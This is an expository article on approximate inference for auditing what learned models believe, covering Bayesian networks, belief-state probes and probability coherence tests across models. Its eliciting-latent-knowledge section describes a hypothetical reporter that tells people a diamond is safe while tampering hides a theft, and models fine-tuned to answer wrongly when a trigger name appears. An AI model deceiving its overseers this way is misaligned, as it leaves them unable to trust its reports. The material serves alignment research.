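# Approximate inference for auditing what large learned models believe

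## Learned models as probability distributions

Approximate inference estimates probabilities that a model implies but that would take too long to calculate exactly. It applies to large learned models, such as the language models behind chatbots, because each of them either is a probability distribution or contains one. An auditor who wants to know what such a model treats as true can therefore put a *query* to it. A query is a request for the probability of one event under a distribution, usually given that another event, called the *evidence*, holds.

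Interest in such audits comes partly from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a rule that an AI system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. The paper points out that checking this rule requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. Queries define that task exactly, but the calculations soon become too long to carry out.

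### The alarm example

A *joint distribution* gives a probability to every complete state of affairs, and those probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a plant has a valve, a sensor and an alarm. The valve is faulty with probability 0.01 and the sensor, independently, with probability 0.05. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if the valve is faulty (whether or not the sensor is), 0.30 if only the sensor is faulty, and 0.01 if neither is. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the probability of each of the eight possible states. The state with a faulty valve, a working sensor and a sounding alarm has probability 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.009025.

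| Valve fault | Sensor fault | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.000475 | 0.000025 |
| yes | no | 0.009025 | 0.000475 |
| no | yes | 0.014850 | 0.034650 |
| no | no | 0.009405 | 0.931095 |

A *marginal* query asks for the probability of an event whatever else may be the case, so the answer is a sum over everything else. The column for a sounding alarm adds up to P(alarm) = 0.033755, or 0.0338. A *conditional* query divides one such sum by another:

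$$P(\text{valve fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.000475 + 0.009025}{0.033755} \approx 0.281$$

This way of answering, by listing every state and adding up, is *enumeration*.

The faults are *latent variables* because the model includes them but an operator in the control room hears only the alarm. The operator's distribution over the faults before the alarm is the *prior*. Conditioning on the alarm gives the *posterior*, which puts 0.014 on both faults, 0.267 on the valve alone, 0.440 on the sensor alone and 0.279 on neither. The alarm therefore raises the probability of a valve fault from 1% to 28%, but a sensor fault is still more likely, at 45%. If the operator then opens the sensor and finds it broken, the probability of a valve fault drops to 0.000475 / 0.015325, about 0.031, because the broken sensor already explains the alarm. Conditioning on the alarm has made two independent faults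 dependent, and approximate methods often lose this kind of dependence.

### Four ways to define a joint distribution

The alarm is a small *Bayesian network*. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, describes such a network as a graph with arrows and no cycles, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product:

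$$P(X_1, \dots, X_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

Describing thirty yes/no variables with at most three parents each takes at most 240 numbers in total, whereas a full table takes over a billion. A query divides the variables into those whose probabilities are wanted, those whose values are given as evidence, and the rest, which the calculation sums over. The arrows do not by themselves indicate causes. As Deleu explains, graphs with different arrows can encode the same conditional independencies, so probabilities of this kind do not determine what would happen if someone intervened.

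A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code with two additions: random choices, and statements that condition on something observed. The alarm example can be written with three random choices. Programs can also define distributions that nobody could draw as a graph or write as a table. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) gives the example of a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on one image yields a posterior over the strings that could have produced it. If noise has smudged a letter, the posterior divides its probability between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY". The probabilities such a program supplies don't have to add up to 1. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) treats recovering the posterior from an unnormalized distribution as the core computational problem of the field. In the alarm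 table, the four numbers under "alarm sounds" are an unnormalized posterior, and their sum, 0.0338, is the normalizing constant.

*Language models* work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over finite strings. The network computes only the probability of each next token given the tokens before it. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the final token, which marks the end of the text.

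That product is a distribution over finite texts only if the probability that a text never ends is zero, which is not guaranteed. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that it is zero for transformers, the architecture of most large language models, if they have a fixed depth and use the usual soft attention. The proof shows that the network's internal vectors stay inside one bounded region however long the text grows, so the probability of ending at each step never drops below some fixed ε > 0. The probability that a text is longer than n tokens is then at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about transformers, but argues that simple recurrent networks and some sampling rules need a definition that allows infinite strings. Nucleus sampling is one such rule, because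 it discards the least likely tokens at each step and may discard the end-of-text token with them. An auditor therefore has to specify whether a query is about the distribution of the network alone or of the network with its sampling rule.

Conditioning a language model on an opening is cheap, since the network does precisely that at every step. Evidence that comes later in the text is another matter. Suppose a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and that a certain ending follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Given the ending, the probability of A is 0.9. A program that merely blocks every other ending when the time comes will still start with A half the time. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reviews work on this gap between constraining each step locally and sampling from the correct global posterior.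 In the notation of *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, the correct posterior multiplies the model's probability p(x) by a non-negative weight φ(x) and divides by the total:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\varphi(x)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\varphi(y)}$$

When φ is 1 for texts that satisfy a condition and 0 for all others, this is ordinary conditioning, and the denominator is the probability of the evidence.

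A *latent world model* predicts observations, such as camera images, by way of a compact internal state. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built one into DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. At each time step t the model updates a memory h from the previous memory, latent state and action. A dynamics predictor then gives a distribution over the new latent state z, and a decoder gives a distribution over the observation x. For a fixed sequence of actions, the product over time is a joint distribution over latent states and observations:

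$$P(x_{1:T}, z_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t \mid h_t)\, p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Another network, the encoder, infers the latent state from an observation. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the encoder in models of this type as giving a posterior over latents and the decoder as modelling observations. The encoder's posterior is only approximate, and training pulls it and the dynamics predictor's output towards each other. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, the whole Dreamer line and many later systems separate a deterministic memory from a random latent state.

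Two limitations matter when querying a world model as a probability distribution. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) objects that Dreamer-type models predict products of separate distributions over the parts of a future latent state, which leaves out how the parts vary together. Other world models have no decoder. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), for example, predict their own representation of the future, and standard training never fits a probability for the observation. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) shows that a probabilistic version can serve as a classical latent-variable model, but only with a map from latent states back to observations. Without an explicit map, the architecture may still imply a distribution over observations, but possibly one that can't be evaluated.

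### Where enumeration fails

A set of n yes/no variables has 2^n possible states. Thirty variables give about a billion states, which a computer can list, but three hundred give about 2 × 10^90. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. In world models, the growth comes from the latent state. Each latent variable in the 200-million-parameter DreamerV3 has 64 possible codes, so just ten of these variables have about 10^18 joint settings at a single time step.

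*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) works out how much computation particular queries need. Computing the probabilities for the next token takes one run of the network. Computing them for the token K steps ahead means summing over every path in between, and a vocabulary of size V gives V^(K−1) paths. For GPT-2, an early language model with 50,257 tokens, and K = 30, that is about 10^136 paths. A Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one, would need on the order of K × V² operations, fewer than 10^11, because all paths that reach the same token at the same step can merge. Paths can't merge this way in a neural sequence model because the next token depends on the whole history.

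Inference can be easy even when the number of states is infinite. Suppose the unknown is the bias of a coin, which can take any value between 0 and 1. If the prior belongs to the beta family, the posterior does too, and the sum (here an integral) has a known formula. Starting from a flat prior, one toss that lands heads gives an expected bias of 2/3. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* describes this as a special property of the example and the integral as intractable in general. For most queries, large neural models have no such formula, and inference is provably hard in the worst case.

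### Measuring the error of an answer

If exact answers can't be computed, the size of the error matters. *Absolute error* is the distance between the estimate and the truth, and *relative error* is that distance divided by the truth. An estimate of 0.30 for P(valve fault | alarm) has an absolute error of 0.019 and a relative error of about 7%. The posterior probability of both faults is 0.014, so the same absolute error there would be a relative error of about 130%.

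Conditional queries are sensitive to this difference because they divide by the probability of the evidence. Suppose a method estimates P(valve fault and alarm) and P(alarm) each to within 0.01. Their ratio could still come out anywhere from 0 to 0.82. If each estimate instead has a relative error of at most 10%, the ratio is off by at most about 22%.

The other two measures compare whole distributions. An approximation could give the exact posterior probability of each fault, 0.281 and 0.454, but treat the two faults as independent given the alarm.

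| Faults | True posterior | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.014 | 0.128 |
| valve only | 0.267 | 0.154 |
| sensor only | 0.440 | 0.326 |
| neither | 0.279 | 0.392 |

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. Here it is 0.227, and the event with the largest difference is "exactly one fault", which has probability 0.707 in the true posterior and 0.480 in the approximation. An auditor who checked only the two single-fault queries would find no error. A small total variation distance limits the absolute error of every unconditional query, but the relative error for rare events can still be large. With a distance of 0.01, an approximation can assign a probability of about one in a hundred to an event whose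 true probability is one in a million, which is a relative error of 10,000.

*KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions p and q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{x} p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence is an average under the first. The divergence is 0.153 nats from the true posterior to the approximation and 0.233 nats in the opposite order, mostly because the approximation puts so much weight on a double fault that hardly ever happens. If an approximation gave the double fault zero probability, KL(true ‖ approximation) would be infinite, even if the total variation distance were only 0.014. Hafner and colleagues guard against infinite divergence in DreamerV3 by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the latent predictions, so that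 no code has probability zero.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Methods of approximate inference come with guarantees of very different strength. The weakest in common use is that the answer becomes exact *in the limit*. For example, a program can estimate P(valve fault | alarm) by simulating the plant many times, discarding every run in which the alarm stays silent, and reporting the share of the remaining runs that have a valve fault. That share converges to 0.281 as the number of runs grows, but convergence alone does not bound the error after any given number of runs.

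A *work bound* specifies in advance how many draws are enough for a given accuracy. If the draws are independent and come from the true posterior, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 18,445 of them put the estimate within 0.01 of the truth with probability at least 95%. The alarm sounds in only 3.38% of runs, so collecting that many draws takes about 546,000 simulated runs on average. The guarantee doesn't hold if the draws are correlated or biased, and the resulting numbers would look just the same.

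The remaining kind is an *answer-specific bound*, an error limit that the method calculates for the particular answer it produced. Suppose the enumeration of the alarm table stops after the four states without a valve fault. Their probabilities add up to 0.99, so those of the unexamined states add up to 0.01. P(alarm) must then lie between 0.0243 and 0.0343, and P(valve fault | alarm) cannot exceed 0.292, whatever the missing entries are. Boyd and colleagues use beam search to obtain the lower side of such a bound for language models. The search collects high-probability continuations that satisfy the query, and their total probability can never exceed the true answer. A correct bound can still be too loose to be useful, as "at least 0" is for any probability.

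Dalrymple and colleagues make similar distinctions in a scale from 0 to 10 for methods that verify the safety of AI systems. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is at level 6, a method with error bounds at finite times is at level 8, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees, and those guarantees all depend on a model of the world that may be wrong.

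## What counts as a belief of a learned model

An error bound applies to one query on one distribution, and a learned model usually has several distributions that could count as its beliefs. A language model assigns a probability to every text. It can also output a number when asked how likely something is. Its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute, may encode a posterior over things the text never mentions. In an explicit world model, such as the alarm network, an auditor can query a named variable directly. These distributions can give different probabilities for the same fact even when an auditor computes each one exactly.

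### Text probabilities and stated probabilities

A sentence's probability under a language model measures how likely the sentence is to occur as text. If the training data often repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model could give "Moon" a probability of 0.6 after the words "The Great Wall of China is visible from the". When asked how likely it is that the wall is visible from the Moon, the same model could answer "2%", because texts that discuss the question usually debunk the myth. The two numbers don't conflict, because the 0.6 is the probability of a word in a text, while the 2% is an answer about the wall. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* separates the statement "X is true" from the statement "someone wrote X" because people write many false things, by mistake or on purpose.

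The probability a model assigns to a sentence also depends on the sentence's length and wording. If each token has a probability of about 0.2, a false sentence of 8 tokens has a probability of about 3 × 10^-6 and a true sentence of 20 tokens about 10^-14. The false sentence is more probable here because it is shorter, so comparing the two probabilities doesn't show which sentence is true.

A model states a probability as text, so it also assigns a probability to each answer it could give. For example, it might output "2%" with probability 0.5, "5%" with probability 0.3 and "90%" with probability 0.2. The most likely answer is 2%, but the average is 20.5%, and an auditor who asks only once could get any of the three answers. Asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability of "yes" can give yet another number. The auditor needs separate tests to check whether such answers could all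 come from one distribution.

A model's outputs may also differ from what its activations encode. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) built a language model that gives hints about a secret word without revealing it. They still recovered the word from the activations using the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token probabilities, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features.

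The alarm network avoids this ambiguity because its builder named each variable, so P(valve fault | alarm) = 0.281 is only about the valve. In a learned model, someone first has to find the variable and show that its label is correct.

### Posteriors over weights and posteriors about the model

Two other distributions also go by the name of posterior. Training normally produces a single set of weights w, but other weights may fit the training data D just as well. A Bayesian statistician would average over all of them:

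$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\, P(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose that two sets of weights fit the data equally well, but one gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The average is 0.7. The trained network has only one of these sets, so it outputs either 0.9 or 0.5, and its output doesn't show that the other set gives a different probability. Bengio wants to train a network to approximate the average. The alternative is to sample weights, for example with a Markov chain, and average their predictions.

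The auditor's posterior is a distribution over facts about the model. After seeing ten answers, an auditor might be 95% sure that the model assigns an event a probability above 0.8. That 95% is the auditor's confidence about the model, and it can rise to 99% with more testing while the model's own probability stays the same.

### Belief states in activations

Most of the evidence for posteriors in activations comes from *hidden Markov models* (HMMs). An HMM is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can maintain a posterior over the hidden states, called the *belief state*. Let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. An observer with belief state η, written as a row of probabilities, updates it on seeing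 x as follows:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x given all earlier tokens.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. An observer's belief state is the probability they assign to each hidden state, which starts at one third for all three. Seeing an A changes the belief state to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, it becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), and if another A follows, it becomes (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the belief states from all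 possible sequences form a fractal inside it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences without showing it the hidden states. For every input, they recorded the residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They then used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wa + c from the activations a to the correct belief state b. The map's output reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of projecting 64 dimensions onto a desired shape.

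In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so this result can't show that the network tracks anything beyond those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. Many of this process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the encoded ones (R² = 0.95), whereas distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%. No single layer encoded the geometry well, and it appeared only in the joined activations of all the layers, so an auditor who probed one layer at a time would have missed it. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task without encoding the belief states linearly.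 Failure to recover the posterior with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention builds the full geometry by moving information around within the space of belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues studied larger models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six open language models 20,000-letter prompts, each generated by one of 40 HMMs, so a model had to infer both which HMM generated the prompt and that HMM's current hidden state. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the models had settled on a process. After that point, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

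Those R² values are weak evidence on their own, because sequences in which each letter depended on at most one earlier letter also gave surprisingly high values for most of the processes. The evidence is stronger for two of the four families of processes, where the probes recovered more of the belief state than the next-token probabilities could account for. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test on text closer to ordinary language, generated so that a hidden variable steers its content. The belief state in a model trained on that text was a noisier version of an ideal observer's. A control model that had seen the same eight hidden states, but had not learned how one constrains the next, came within about 0.08 of the first model's R².

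In each of these experiments, the researchers chose the process and could calculate the correct posterior. The 2024 study used only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states of natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, which would force a network to compress them. They also expect the correct posterior to become too hard to compute. An auditor of an ordinary language model therefore has no known posterior to fit a probe to.

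### The DreamerV3 audit

DreamerV3, the Minecraft-playing agent, computes a posterior over latent codes at every step, but the codes aren't labeled with meanings such as "valve fault". An auditor still needs a readout that maps the model's internal state to the variable of interest, and must decide which part of that state to read.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested six internal surfaces of DreamerV3 at four training checkpoints, using a two-coordinate query about the current state of the task. A surface passed only if a readout reached a pre-set accuracy on both coordinates. Each test covered 2,048 starting states from 64 groups of environments not used to fit the readout.

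| Internal surface | Checkpoints passed (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Posterior logits, centred | 4 |
| Posterior probabilities | 2 |
| One sampled set of codes | 0 |
| Most probable codes | 0 |
| Deterministic memory | 0 |
| Memory and sampled codes together | 0 |

In a test on four other training runs, Vakalis replaced the exact logits with approximations built from 1 to 1,024 samples of the codes. The approximations got steadily closer with more samples, but no number of samples in that range passed on both coordinates in all four runs. The exact logits passed in every run.

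Vakalis does not establish why the samples fell short. One plausible reason is that they carry little information about improbable codes. Suppose one code has a probability of 0.001 and another 0.0002. Their logits differ by 1.6, which a linear readout can easily use. But in 1,024 draws, the more probable code has a 36% chance of never appearing and the less probable one an 81% chance, so a readout often can't tell them apart from the sample. This explanation would also fit the failure of the posterior probabilities themselves at two checkpoints, since the probabilities of rare codes all lie in a narrow range near zero.

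The model's imagined futures run on the memory and the sampled codes, where the readout failed. A readout from the logits can therefore show that information about the present is available without showing that it reaches the model's predictions. Vakalis tested such predictions in other world models, but not in DreamerV3. In three versions of a model trained on a simulated running animal, the current speed was readable with an R² of about 0.6. But their predictions of the effects of actions over five steps were less accurate than assuming no effect, with R² between −6.3 and −3.4. Five versions of a different model avoided that extreme failure, but their imagined outcomes were still less accurate than a readout from the real ones. An accurate readout of the present therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can accurately predict what an action will change.

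### What shows that an encoded posterior is used

A network uses an encoded posterior if changing the posterior changes the network's output in the way the new posterior implies. Probe accuracy can't establish this. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted an ordinary regression probe to the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. The probe recovered the triangle of belief states almost perfectly, but shifting the activations along the directions it had found hardly changed the next-token probabilities.

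A *ridge* probe, which adds a penalty λ on large weights, gave a very different result. Its error in reading the belief state was about 40 times as large, but when Emneby and colleagues used it to change the belief state, the error in the resulting predictions was about 110 times smaller. The reason lies in the weight that regression puts on each direction v in which the activations vary:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda / n}$$

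Here f is the target, σ_v² is the variance of the activations along v, and n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction with variance 10^-8 and covariance 10^-6 gets a weight of 100, while one with variance 5 and covariance 1 gets a weight of 0.2. Setting λ/n to 0.01 reduces the first weight to 0.0001 and leaves the second almost unchanged. In the Mess3 network, over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with almost no variance, and changing the activations along it had almost no effect.

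Testing on fresh data doesn't reliably expose such a probe. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the ordinary probe still read the belief state about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. The ridge probe also has limits. Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by trying interventions, which required knowing what the output should be after each one. When they tested probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, an open language model, even the best ridge probe removed only about half of the error.

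Other recent studies also require interventions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires that changing a proposed internal state change predictions in the specific way the known process implies, and uses an untrained transformer as a baseline. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) treats decoding tests alone as insufficient and adds an experiment that replaces the encoded belief.

Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief states that their language models encoded for the last ten tokens of a prompt. In the final third of the layers, this moved the output towards the predictions that the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not move the output closer to those predictions. Because their regression predicts activations from belief states, it does not divide by the variance of the activations and avoids the fault that Emneby and colleagues describe. However, a belief state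 contains the next-token probabilities, and these alone could explain the change in output. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

A successful intervention on a posterior shows only that the model uses it for the output that changed. The posterior could drive next-token predictions on a string of letters and have no effect on the model's answer when someone asks about the hidden state.

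### The vault and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates that gap between a model's predictions and its answers with a thought experiment. An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. A learned *predictor* takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. A planner then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people, but some of those actions could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

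The obvious remedy is to ask the model what it believes. Christiano and colleagues imagine training a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor had a variable for the contents of each point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and outputs that.

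1. The predictor draws its conclusions by inference in a Bayesian network. If it predicts an image of a diamond because of tampering, the tampering must show up in its joint distribution.
2. People write the training answers using their own, different network, and they see only the video and the actions.
3. The training set contains only situations that people understand, so their answers are correct.
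4. In those situations the direct translator gives the correct answer. So does the human simulator, because people do.
5. Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, and the loss gives no reason to expect the translator.
6. After training, the planner may find actions that deceive people. The translator would then report the tampering, and the simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

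The conclusion is only that training *could* produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. But if people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes. The assumption in step 1 is a simplification. They defend it by arguing that a dependable method should not fail just because a predictor happens to work this way. The same worry applies to language models, even when no vault is involved. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that always calculates what its questioner most likely believes. When asked for a superintelligent insight, the model answers that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems.

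Better training data can expose a reporter that simulates human observers, but not one that performs perfect inference in the human network. To produce this data, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that someone might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates those observers would give wrong answers in training, but one that performs perfect inference would check all one hundred, find number 9 and match the operator's answers. It would still fail on an attack that relies on physics missing from the human network.

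A small calculation shows the size of the possible error. Suppose the human network gives theft a prior probability of 0.01, and gives a missing diamond a 0.001 probability of still appearing on camera, since people have ruled out every trick they know. A diamond that is still in the room always appears. Given a video that shows the diamond, exact enumeration yields

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{video}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.001}{0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.00001$$

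The predictor's network also includes a memory fault that people don't know about. Under the predictor's distribution, the planned actions remove the diamond with probability 0.98, and the fault makes the camera show a diamond whether or not it is there. The video therefore gives no information about the theft, so its probability stays at 0.98. The figure of 0.00001 is the exact answer to a question about what people should conclude, so more sampling or enumeration will not move it towards 0.98.

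Extending the human network might close the gap, for example by using AI systems that help people do science. Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process of explanation. A network chosen purely for its predictions may not have a variable for "diamond", and people could then use it to label only the video itself. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, therefore describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

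*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports more encouraging experimental results from language models fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still tracked the correct answer. The researchers could check the probes because they knew the correct answers, whereas in the vault people lack correct answers for exactly the cases in which the two reporters differ. Bengio's proposal, a predictor trained on statements already known to be true, leaves that part of the problem open, because he accepts that the system might know something and answer "unknown".

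## Whether a model's stated probabilities fit together

A set of probability answers is *coherent* if one distribution could have produced all of them. An auditor who wants to treat a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs needs to check coherence first, because approximate inference approximates a posterior, and no posterior exists if no distribution fits the answers. A Markov chain built from a model's conditional answers has the same problem if those conditionals are inconsistent. The problem is limited to stated probabilities, since a language model's distribution over texts is a single distribution whatever numbers the texts contain.

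### Identities and sure losses

Coherent answers must satisfy the identities of probability theory. The complement rule requires P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The conjunction rule requires P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), so a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. The law of total probability splits an event X over the possible states of another variable z:

$$P(X) = \sum_{z} P(z)\, P(X \mid z)$$

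In the alarm example, let z be whether the valve is faulty. The right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.0245 = 0.0338, which matches P(alarm) from the table. A model that gave these four numbers but answered 0.10 when asked directly for P(alarm) would be incoherent, even though 0.10 is a valid probability on its own.

Anyone who bets according to incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election, and it answered 50%. In a separate chat, it gave a 55% chance that someone other than a Democrat would win. Suppose a buyer accepts these as fair prices for two contracts, each of which pays $1 if its event happens. The contracts cost $1.05 together and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 5 cents whoever wins. A set of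 bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the combined range. The gap is 0.0334. The bettor needs three equal bets to exploit it, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is a third of the gap, 0.0111. The smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent is also 0.0111 each, raising the first two and lowering the third. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the stock did. But adding more events can raise the score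 and never lower it, so a score of zero shows coherence only on the questions the auditor asked.

### The Latent Coherence study

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities follow the law of total probability when the model has to infer z from evidence. The idea came from Scientist AI, a proposed predictor whose training would penalize such inconsistencies. Potash wanted to know whether current models already avoid them without that training.

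In one item, news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt says that 30% of such claims are true and that 65% of sources are careful. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. It then lists the sources' track records and their current reports, including one from the Vigoum Gazette that the plant will not close. Here X is the closure and z is whether the Gazette is careful. Given everything in the prompt, exact enumeration yields a probability of 0.258 that the Gazette is careful. The probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

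$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

which is the correct answer to the direct question as well. These are the true values for the item, not a model's answers. A model can miss all of them and still be coherent, as long as its own numbers satisfy the same equation.

Potash asked for P(X), each P(z) and each P(X | z) in separate calls, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He combined the answers about z into an indirect estimate D of P(X), and compared it with the direct answer in log-odds:

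$$r = \ln\frac{\hat{P}(X)}{1-\hat{P}(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. If a model gave the correct value for every part of the plant item but answered 0.40 to the direct question, its residual r would be 0.41. Other items used inspection logs with three possible faults, tables of counts, and claims made of several linked sub-claims with invented names. Some items stated every probability, and others used only words such as "usually".

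Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the average size of r on the items with an inferred z, along with estimates of how much of the inconsistency is noise.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
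| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The direct and indirect probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Longer reasoning didn't explain the ranking, since the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek used about 16,900.

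To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash put some of the questions in three wordings. Suppose one question has residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 in the three wordings, and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The first set averages out to zero, which suggests an unstable answer. The second stays near 0.6, which suggests answers that really do conflict. The variance across wordings, averaged over all questions, estimates the noise variance σ². An average over three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so Potash subtracts it from the mean square of the averages:

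$$(\text{persistent residual})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{r}_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{3}$$

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and almost the same noise, but GLM's inconsistency mostly averages out and Gemini's doesn't. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

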